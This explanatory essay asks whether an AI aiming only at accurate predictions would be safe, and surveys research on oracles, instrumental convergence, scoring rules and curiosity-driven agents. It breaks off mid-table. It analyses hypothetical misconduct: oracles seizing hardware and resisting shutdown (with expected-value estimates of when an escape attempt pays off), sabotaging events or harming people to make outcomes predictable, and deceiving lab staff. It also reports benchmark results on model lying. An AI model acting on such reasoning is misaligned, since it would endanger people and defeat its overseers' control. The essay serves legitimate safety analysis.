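# Would an AI that aims only at accuracy be safe?

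## What it means for an AI to aim only at accuracy

An AI system has an *epistemic objective* if its only preferences concern the accuracy of its beliefs or predictions, or the knowledge it gains. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building it around such an objective. The question is whether a system like this would leave people alone.

People hope that an AI that aims only at accuracy would be safe partly because it seems to have no motive to change the world. Familiar stories of AI catastrophe begin with a machine that has such a motive. In the best-known one, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. An AI that aims only at accuracy can be right about a world with few paperclips as easily as about one with many. Accuracy is also much easier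 to write down than human values. One line of algebra can define the accuracy of a forecast, but Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that even a person buying a household product weighs price, safety, beauty, reliability and many other things, and could not state the weights.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, expect an AI that aims only at accuracy to help with forecasting and scientific work, and to serve as a check on other AI systems. Their design, Scientist AI, relies on the difference between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. A system can predict an agent's actions without sharing the agent's goals, just as a detective can work out a burglar's next move without wanting to steal.

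### Agents, oracles and goals

An *agent* is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects it expects them to have. A *terminal goal* (many philosophers write "final goal") is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps to reach a terminal goal. A robot whose terminal goal is to deliver coffee has an instrumental goal of staying switched on, because it can't deliver coffee when it is off.

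It is hard to tell from outside whether a system has goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses a rough test, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is probably one of its goals. Likewise, an agent has accuracy as a goal if it ends up well informed in whatever circumstances people put it, even when they try to keep information from it.

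An *oracle* is an AI system whose only job is to answer questions, and a *predictor* is a system that outputs probabilities. Either may or may not be an agent. A predictor may only compute an output from an input, or it may choose its answers based on what people will do after reading them.

The standard account of how goals relate to intelligence is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligence could care only about the decimals of pi. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay clever for long. He defends a narrower version, in which high intelligence constrains goals very little.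 If that is right, a highly intelligent machine could care only about being accurate, but high intelligence alone would not guarantee that a machine is curious or kind.

In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, reason better, improve their technology and gain more resources, because these help with so many final goals. A machine that calculates pi, for example, can calculate more digits if it has more computers and nobody unplugs it.

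Bostrom's list also includes information, but with a limit. In the usual formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value, so an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to stop learning at some point. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake lacks that reason.

Critics have challenged the inference that an AI would be dangerous because power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish the third. Agents usually have several goals, and each limits what they will do for the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares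 about other people and the rule of law.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses formal decision theory and reaches a middle position. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but limited use for it in prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Heylighen is more dismissive, arguing that neither of Bostrom's theses applies to language models because they learn human values along with human knowledge from their training texts.

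These replies are much weaker against an agent that aims *only* at accuracy. Thorstad stays out of the bank vault because he has other values, which such an agent lacks by definition. Heylighen's point has the same problem. If a language model behaves decently because it learned decency from its texts, that decency does not come from aiming at accuracy. Thorstad's demand for an argument about degree still stands, because the fact that more computing power would help an agent does not establish how far it would go to get it.

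Thorstad also quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which the search for knowledge itself causes the harm. A superintelligence that must find a cure for cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in every living person, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, about this plan, and it rejected the plan on moral grounds. This is decent evidence that the model knows what people would think of the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent with that single goal would do.

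### Scoring a forecast

To aim at accuracy, a system or its designers need a way to measure it. Measuring the accuracy of probabilities takes some care, because a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on the day. In meteorology, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging", or choosing forecasts to improve their scores instead of saying what they thought the weather would be. To discourage this, he proposed what is now known as the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

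Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and a forecaster reports *q*. With probability 0.7 the event happens and the forecaster loses (1 − *q*)². With probability 0.3 it does not, and the loss is *q*². The expected loss is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term on the right vanishes only at *q* = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.21. A bolder report of 0.9 costs 0.25 on average, and a report of certainty costs 0.30. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

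If the loss were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that gap, the expected loss would be 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, or 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This falls until *q* reaches 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming a certainty she does not have. Under a *proper scoring rule*, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is *strictly* proper, which means that no other report does as well. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains.

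Some measures of accuracy lack this property. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews influential tests of language models and finds that many of them mark answers simply right or wrong. A model taking such a test gets full marks for a lucky guess but none for admitting that it doesn't know, so a developer who trains it to do well on these tests rewards it for bluffing.

The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) for an event of probability *p*. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) stresses that even a perfect forecaster therefore expects some loss when the outcome is uncertain. The expected loss is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero for a certain event.

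All of this assumes that reporting the forecast doesn't change the 0.7 probability. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and note that most later work takes it for granted. Real forecasts often violate it. For example, a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and a gloomy economic outlook changes what investors do.

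Once a report can shift the probability of an event, the forecaster can also lower the expected loss by making the event more predictable, which shrinks the leftover term. A proper scoring rule can therefore reward self-fulfilling forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that, in this setting, the reports with the best expected score generally don't match the forecaster's beliefs.

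The forecaster must also care only about the *expected* score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst whose pay follows a quadratic rule like Brier's and who thinks a project has a 75 per cent chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50 per cent pays 75 whatever happens, and a cautious analyst may prefer that. This seems the lesser problem for AI, since a training process that minimises average loss has no such built-in caution.

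### Where the accuracy sits

People who say that an AI "aims at accuracy" may mean any of three arrangements, and the case for safety differs for each. A program that forecasts traffic jams on a ring road can illustrate all three.

Engineers might fit the program to last year's traffic records by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its average error. Accuracy is then measured by a *loss computed on fixed past data*. The program's outputs can't change last year's traffic jams, so the condition behind proper scoring holds, and the program can't reduce its loss by influencing traffic. But the loss is part of the process that built the program, and it does not follow that the program itself wants a low loss or wants anything.

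Training can also give a system a goal that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also learned to collect keys for their own sake. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. That agent learned by acting in a game, which is quite different from fitting a model to old records. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a system's goal is to minimise the quantity that its training minimised.

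Now suppose drivers read the program's forecasts. Every night the engineers score versions of the program on the day's traffic and keep the ones that did best. Accuracy is now a *score computed on future outcomes that the system can affect*. Versions whose forecasts happen to make traffic more predictable will tend to score well and be kept, even though no version planned this.

Researchers already score AI forecasts of future events. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, collects their probabilities for real prediction markets and computes Brier scores once the outcomes are known. These forecasts probably have very little effect on events, and a benchmark only measures performance. The incentive to influence events appears when developers train or select systems on such scores and many people act on the forecasts.

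In the remaining arrangement, accuracy is the *terminal goal of an agent that plans*. This program chooses actions that it expects will make its forecasts come out right. It might publish a forecast to influence drivers. With more power, it might get a lane closed or acquire more computers to model the road. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are claims about agents of this sort. They apply to a program that engineers fitted to old records, or selected on live scores, only if that process happened to produce such an agent.

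It is easy to confuse how a system is trained with what the trained system does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued informally that every oracle will be agent-like, because finding the few correct beliefs among the many possible ones is already a search with a goal. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* summarises the argument. But a training process can carry out that search on past data and produce a system that does not weigh the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues want to build on that possibility, and they rule out any training signal that depends on what deployed predictions bring about. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a program cannot be an agent because it was only trained to minimise error on old records.

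### Accuracy, honesty and truth-seeking

Accuracy here means that an AI's beliefs match the facts. Honesty means that its statements match its beliefs, and truth-seeking means that it acts to find out more. An AI can have any one of these without the others.

A system can have accurate beliefs and still be dishonest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured language models to assert a falsehood, for instance by asking for a press statement in which a falsehood would be convenient, and then asked them neutral questions about the same matter to establish what they believed. The ten models in the main ranking lied in between 27 and 63 per cent of cases. Across a set of 27 models, those with more training compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

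The lie rates are out of date. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the document that Anthropic published with its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 95.4 per cent on the same benchmark. So capable models need not lie as often as the older rates suggest. Ren and colleagues suspected that the differences between models came from developers' choices in design and fine-tuning. If so, developers would have to work on honesty separately.

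Someone who sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but not accurate. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a less innocent form of this, "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for saying something false and also penalises it for saying what it does not believe, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. For example, an AI sales assistant trained this way could come to believe its own false claims about a vacuum cleaner.

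Seeking truth is different from avoiding error or avoiding lies. Evans and colleagues note that a system with no beliefs and no statements is trivially free of both error and lies, but such a system never looks for anything. An agent that does seek truth may have a reason to deceive. For example, if laboratory staff would refuse to run an informative experiment, the agent could learn more by lying to them about what the experiment is for.

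## A question-answering superintelligence that wants more computing power

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined whether an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, would be safe. It started from the worry that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future and might have flawed motives. Giving such a system good motives had turned out to be harder than researchers expected. People want survival, autonomy, pleasure, challenges, good company and much else, all to some extent, so a goal that covers only half the list could be disastrous. An oracle seems to need less from its designers because it acts in the world only by answering questions.

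Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, comparing the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports that he thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle, but that how the three rank on safety is less obvious than it seems. The owner of a good oracle could probably use it to build the other kinds, and could misuse it even if it worked as intended.

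Limiting an AI to answering questions, as an "oracle", restricts its open actions but doesn't determine its goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore concluded only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. The most natural goal for an oracle is to give maximally accurate answers to whatever people ask, and Bostrom judged this goal unsafe in his book. He gave the example of an AI that turns the Solar System into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. He added that an AI with this goal would have a reason to make sure that people asked it easy questions.

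### From correct answers to more hardware

Suppose an oracle is an agent whose terminal goal is to answer as many questions correctly as it can. It earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. An engineer asks it whether a new alloy will crack on the sea floor. The oracle has a 0.90 probability of getting such a question right with its present hardware. Ten times the hardware would let it run finer simulations, which would raise the probability to 0.97.

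The extra hardware therefore adds 0.07 points per question, or 70 more correct answers in every thousand. To choose it, the agent only needs to compare the plan "answer now" with the plan "get the hardware, then answer" and pick the one with the higher expected score. It does not need to like computers or resent its confinement. The score leaves out the price of the hardware and the needs of the people who were using it. Only things that would reduce the number of correct answers count against the plan, such as a missed deadline or a risk that the staff will notice and switch the agent off.

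Sensors are valuable for the same reason. Computing can't reveal a flaw in the alloy that nobody has measured, so the agent may gain more from a microscope than from another processor. Yudkowsky (2008) argued more generally in *Dreams of Friendliness* that the goal of answering questions leads to subgoals of acquiring information, choosing efficient methods and improving one's own code.

Survival is worth even more to the agent than hardware. If it expects to answer another thousand questions on its present machine, it would lose about 900 points by being shut down today, but gain only 70 from the extra hardware. An agent designed to maximise its *total* of correct answers therefore loses a great deal by stopping, whereas one designed to maximise the *share* of its answers that are correct can stop without lowering its score.

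Either agent would gain from choosing its own questions. Yudkowsky imagined a badly built oracle that fills the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions" because these are quick to answer. This absurd outcome follows from a score that counts correct answers whether or not anybody needed them.

### Why a predictable world scores better

The agent can also improve its score by changing the thing it predicts. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of an event with probability *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at *p* = 0.7. If the agent can raise that probability to 0.99, the expected loss falls by about 95 per cent, to 0.0099, and its forecasts are honest both before and after the change.

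Learning more about the event lowers the loss in a different way. Suppose a ferry sails on 70 per cent of days, and a wind gauge would divide all days into two equally common kinds, good days when the ferry sails with probability 0.95 and doubtful days when it sails with probability 0.45. The expected loss is then 0.0475 on a good day and 0.2475 on a doubtful one, an average of 0.1475.

| What the agent does | Share of days on which the ferry sails | Expected Brier loss |
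|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from what it knows | 70% | 0.21 |
| Installs a wind gauge | 70% | 0.1475 |
| Makes the ferry sail in nearly all weather | 99% | 0.0099 |
| Sabotages the ferry | 1% | 0.0099 |

The wind gauge does not affect whether the ferry runs, and most people would call it the honest way to become a better forecaster, but it improves the score the least of the three changes. The two kinds of interference improve the score equally, because *p*(1 − *p*) has the same value at 0.01 as at 0.99. An agent that cares only about the score would choose the easier one, which is usually breaking the ferry rather than making it run in a storm.

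A participant in an online discussion of oracles imagined an AI that is given a patient's data and asked about the patient's medical status. From the data alone, it can give an answer that is 90 per cent reliable. If it can escape and kill the patient, it can raise the reliability to 100 per cent, so it does. The killing helps the AI only if the question is about the future, or if the graders examine the patient afterwards. A later death does not make an answer about the patient's condition at the time of the question any more correct.

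Another forum example concerns a model that predicts what a camera will record. The model would score highest by taking control of the camera and feeding it a blank signal for ever, because it could then always predict "blank" correctly. It would also have a reason to defend the camera against anyone who might restore the picture, and the example ends with the death of all humans. One can blame the designers, who scored the model on predicting the signal when they wanted accurate predictions of the scene in front of the lens. The patient example is harder to blame on a badly defined goal, because the patient has actually died and the prognosis is correct.

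*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, describes the same two incentives for an oracle, to steer its users towards easy and useless problems and to simplify or control the world. It quotes a motto for the second: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An oracle might do some of this without operating any equipment itself, since people act on its answers.

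### What the argument needs

The derivation applies only if the agent plans, its goal lasts long enough for new hardware to help, and its actions can change its score. A program that only turns questions into answers never compares answering now with getting hardware first. An agent that must answer within a second and does not care about its score on later questions (which researchers call *myopia*) has no use for computers that will arrive next week. If the same agent had a month to answer, it would want them.

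An agent cannot change the thousandth decimal digit of pi, so it has no reason to try. But more hardware can raise its chance of reporting the digit correctly. Asking only about fixed facts therefore removes the incentive to make the world more predictable, but not the incentive to acquire resources. Both incentives disappear when engineers fit a program to old records on hardware they have chosen.

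### The "tool AI" objection

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption that such an AI would plan. This was part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk, and the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take the route, ask for another or ignore it. Google Maps isn't trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to trick anybody.

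Karnofsky put the difference in terms of instructions. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given an existing set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool describes the calculation to the user, including the likely results and the alternatives. Where programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out, and Karnofsky thought that they could do this in most or all modern software. He complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had taken it for granted that an oracle is an agent trapped in a box. (Bostrom's book two years later did treat tools as a separate category.)

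He also answered the worry about sensors. A tool treats its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it can report what to collect and why. It could likewise report that ten times the hardware would raise its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97, and its owners could decide whether to buy any. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, illustrates his idea with an AI that people have asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. With a tool, people can read both plans and reject the first.

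Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 that an English instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is far from a design. A program cannot solve hard problems by listing every possible action and scoring each one, which is the method Karnofsky's description suggests. It has to search cleverly, and the answers it finds will depend on how it searches. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. After computer scientists proved that some positions need at least 20 moves, they took another 15 years to find an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. People had to do original research and write new programs to find those solutions, because thinking hard about a cube would not have been enough. To outdo them, an AI must also be able to do original research and write new programs.

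He also doubted that users could judge a tool's output. If it printed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they could not check that the protein would fold as the tool predicted. Designers might respond by rewarding explanations that leave users with accurate beliefs, but this makes the user's state of mind part of the objective. It may then be easier for the system to change the user, or the facts, than to explain the plan.

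Yudkowsky's examples make a good case that following a plan one cannot check is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that a program which prints such a plan would want more hardware for itself. That conclusion does not follow if the program keeps calculating separate from acting, as Karnofsky proposes, and does not choose its calculations or wording for their effects on the world. Whether a very capable system would meet these conditions is an open question, and the analogy with Google Maps cannot settle it, because Google Maps does no original research.

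Karnofsky was too optimistic about what people would build. He argued that we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. Yudkowsky pointed out that plenty of software, such as cars' stability control and high-frequency trading programs, already acted without human approval. Commenters on the LessWrong post predicted that speed and convenience would lead people to hand over more and more control. Developers now sell AI agents as ordinary products.

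### Would the goal last?

The idea that an AI would hold on to its goals comes from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about "basic AI drives" in 2008. Häggström (2018), a mathematical statistician who takes AI risk seriously, was a sympathetic critic who looked for weaknesses in their theory from four directions in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*.

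One of his challenges is that the theory can lead to contradictions when a goal refers to the agent itself. Armstrong's agent that wants to be stupid is an obvious example, but the goal of answering correctly doesn't have this problem.

The challenge he takes from the physicist Max Tegmark applies more directly to oracles. People state goals using their current understanding of the world, and a superintelligence may reach a better understanding in which those terms no longer refer to anything. An AI whose goal is to save souls would not know what to pursue if it concluded that there were no souls. An agent that aims at correct answers also needs some definition of "correct answer". That term seems less likely to lose its meaning than "soul", but the camera example shows that a definition based on signals can end up far from what the designers meant. Gwern's essay raises the same problem for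 restrictions on an oracle, because the oracle's idea of "resources" or of "staying inside the box" could change as it learns.

Häggström also considers moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and come to act on them, whatever goal it started with. An AI that aims at accuracy would presumably want to know these truths. But an agent can know that an act is wrong without caring, and the goal of accuracy gives the AI no reason to act on that knowledge.

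His remaining challenge is that human motivation is messy. In *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), a Philosophical Disquisitions interview about the theory, he also discusses problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals. People often cannot tell which of their own goals are final. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's argument, adds that many people do not seek to improve themselves as the theory predicts. Some reject high-powered careers, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. The review treats these people as evidence against Omohundro, or at least as evidence that he was assuming superintelligent AIs would differ from them.

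This evidence is weak for an agent with a single goal, because a person who turns down a promotion usually wants something else, such as time with her children. The evidence does make it less likely that a real AI would have only one goal. Häggström himself judged the criticisms of the theory to be far from conclusive. He recommended caution about its predictions but called it the only framework available for predicting what a superintelligent AI would want.

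*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, considers a general AI whose goals other agents can partly observe. If those agents treat it better or worse depending on what it wants, it has a reason to change its goals on purpose. By this reasoning, an oracle might adopt a goal its operators liked better if they could read its goals and would switch it off for caring only about accuracy. This change would be welcome, but it depends on the operators still being able to see the oracle's goals and act on what they see. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström do not think their analysis weakens the arguments about risk.

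### How far would it go?

Thorstad objected that arguments for power-seeking do not show how much power an agent would pursue. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the same objection to mathematical results that are supposed to establish this.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares illustrated an early result of this kind with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Its regions contain bits, and each bit is 1, 0 or permanently scrambled. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. It gives each region a weight and tries to maximise the weighted number of 1s. If it gives a region no weight, it will scramble every 1 there whenever the energy is useful elsewhere. It will also scramble the 1s in a region it does care about when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

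Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. As a comparison, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. The wider argument needs a result about many kinds of agents, including those that do care about people. He also sees no reason why designers would give a low weight to the region where humans live.

This is a fair reply about AI in general, but an agent with an epistemic objective gives that region no weight, except to the extent that people are useful to it as a source of data or questions. Thorstad's more recent paper describes a less extreme fault, "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. This fault might support the argument.

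In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a model that does not assume any particular goal. They define power as the ability to reach valuable future states, and they consider every way of shuffling a set of rewards among those states. For most of the shuffled versions, in the model's sense of "most", the agent does best by keeping its options open, so it avoids being switched off. Thorstad objects that keeping options open is not the same as seeking power, and that real designers do not pick rewards by shuffling them. Neither objection applies to the oracle, because we can work out what it would gain from hardware or survival without averaging over unknown goals.

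He also objects that many arguments treat an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why it should not, which he calls the "wise fool problem". This objection works against stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but the oracle has not misunderstood its instructions. It may know exactly why people object to what it is doing.

Thorstad also suggests repairs. Designers could give the human region a large weight, or have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic and scale down the act's value accordingly. These may be good ideas, but each gives the agent a preference about something other than accuracy, so a designer who adopts one has given up on the proposal that accuracy alone is enough.

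Another of his suggestions, a limit on how much the agent can gain, is compatible with a purely epistemic goal. The oracle's score already has such a limit, because no answer can earn more than one point. Suppose an attempt to seize the extra hardware succeeds with probability *s*, and the staff switch the agent off for good if it fails. Leaving the hardware alone earns 0.90 points per question, and the attempt earns 0.97*s* on average. The agent would therefore do better to leave the hardware alone unless it was almost sure of success, with *s* above 0.90/0.97, or about 0.93.

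The limit gives much less protection if success also lets the agent run for longer. Suppose the staff plan to retire the agent after a thousand questions, but it could answer a million if it controlled its own power supply. Its expected score is now 900 points if it makes no attempt and 970,000*s* if it does, so the attempt is the better choice once *s*, the chance of success, is above roughly one in a thousand. In this example, the agent's willingness to take risks comes almost entirely from the prospect of answering more questions, rather than from the better answers that the hardware would allow.

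## Elon Musk's truth-seeking AI and the theory of knowledge-seeking agents

People are useful to an oracle rewarded for correct answers only as a source of questions and data. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has instead proposed an AI that tries to understand the universe, which he thinks would be better for humanity. He expects it to keep people around because they are interesting.

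### Musk's argument in 2023 and 2026

Musk explained the idea on 14 July 2023 in a live audio discussion on Twitter. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes his view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

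He offered this as an alternative to programming a moral code into the machine, which would require choosing whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI which had learned what good behaviour is could easily start doing the opposite. Online writers call this the "Waluigi effect", after a video game character designed as the reverse of the hero Luigi.

In October 2026 Musk returned to the subject with Walter Isaacson, his biographer, in the opening episode of Isaacson's podcast "The Builders". Isaacson started the series to press the people building AI about its dangers, according to Allen's *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (2026). Two Chinese outlets, 虎嗅网 (2026) and 钛媒体 (2026), published long selections from the conversation, both under the title *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"). The wording differs, but in both versions Musk still named truth-seeking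 and curiosity as the most important foundations for a safe AI, and still thought that a curious AI would want to see what humanity becomes.

Musk also warned against forcing an AI to lie. Requiring it to accept two contradictory statements, he said, may drive it mad. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's telling, HAL was ordered to bring the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, and it concluded that it could do both by killing them.

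Musk therefore makes three claims: curiosity would make an AI protect people, forcing falsehoods on an AI makes it dangerous, and true and consistent beliefs make it safe. One can accept some and reject others. For example, a company could stop training its models to repeat falsehoods without expecting curiosity to make them protect people.

Musk seems unsure how much an AI's curiosity would protect people. When Isaacson asked whether AI would take control of everything, he replied that a superintelligence would probably not care about people. He compared its attitude to the way people treat chimpanzees in the jungle, leaving them in their habitat without managing their lives. Being left alone is a much weaker hope than an AI that helps humanity flourish, and the comparison isn't very comforting, because chimpanzees are endangered and laboratories experimented on them for decades.

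### Scott Alexander's objections

Three days after the discussion, Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He was sympathetic to the plan because he values curiosity and dislikes the idea of writing one group's morality into a machine. But he thought that a maximally curious AI would be unsafe and that nobody knew how to build one.

He sums up the safety objection by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well. An AI that finds people interesting may not find them most interesting when they are doing well. It might prefer to watch them suffer, or let half of them flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to experiments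 such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Studying an intact society may also be inefficient, in which case the AI could dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest.

Shin made a related point with a 1967 short story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity but finds people interesting enough to keep five alive to torture.

Alexander's other objection is that developers can train an AI by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. Suppose an AI discovers hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. It may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it is powerful enough, the easiest way to be certain is to empty the solar system. It may be curious only about things that already exist,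 and so stop people from having children because new people would complicate what it is studying. Or it may measure interest by complexity, and so prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex.

The word "interesting" also raises a problem that Musk hoped to avoid. People are more curious about some truths than others. Someone who follows a quarrel between two neighbours for weeks may have no wish to know how many pebbles are on the beach. To make an AI share that preference, its designers would have to give it human tastes, which are about as hard to write down as human morality.

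On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders, because Musk could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose own goal is curiosity would not have to obey. Alexander also saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it start praising Hitler. If the effect were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, since a curious AI could flip into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

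The examples of the empty solar system and the random noise depend on what "curiosity" means. Computer scientists have a precise definition that avoids both problems.

### How to measure what an agent learns

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that has no teacher and no rewards. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, and AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward. Both consider every hypothesis that a computer program could express, so no real machine could run them in full, but researchers can prove theorems about them.

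Most agents that learn from rewards have to divide their time between collecting the rewards they know about and looking for better ones. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this trade-off because its goal is already to explore, as Orseau said in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013).

The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about its world and gives each a prior probability. After every observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are the Bayesian posterior. *Information gain* measures how far the observation has moved them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a formula that also covers uncertainty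 about a human mentor. Without the mentor it becomes

IG = Σ *w*′(*ν*) log₂ [*w*′(*ν*) / *w*(*ν*)]

Here *ν* stands for a hypothesis, *w*(*ν*) is its probability before the observation, *w*′(*ν*) is its probability afterwards, and Σ adds up the results for all hypotheses. With logarithms to base 2, the gain is measured in bits. The agent does not know what it will observe, so for each plan it averages the gain over everything it might observe, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is, and picks the plan with the highest average. It can predict that its beliefs will move but not in which direction, because it would already have moved them in any direction it could predict.

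Suppose an agent finds a lever that either rings a bell or opens a door, and it thinks the two equally likely. It pulls the lever and the bell rings. The probability of the bell hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 1, which contributes 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or one bit, to the information gain. The probability of the door hypothesis drops to zero and contributes nothing. The gain would also have been one bit if the door had opened, so the expected gain is one bit.

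Now suppose the agent tosses a coin that it knows to be fair. Every hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the result multiplies all the hypotheses' probabilities by the same number, and rescaling returns them to their previous values. The ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the agent has gained no information.

The agent gains almost no information from a subject it already understands. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that pulling the lever will ring the bell, and sees a 1 per cent chance that the door will open instead. It would gain about 0.014 bits if the bell rang and 6.64 bits if the door opened, so its expected gain is about 0.08 bits.

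### Why one version gets hooked on noise

Orseau's 2011 agent used a simpler measure. It valued an observation at the negative logarithm of the probability it had given that observation, so it sought observations it considered improbable. *Entropy-seeking* agents of this kind maximise expected surprise. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced surprise with information gain, which produced an *information-seeking* agent.

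| Action | Expected surprise, in bits | Expected information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
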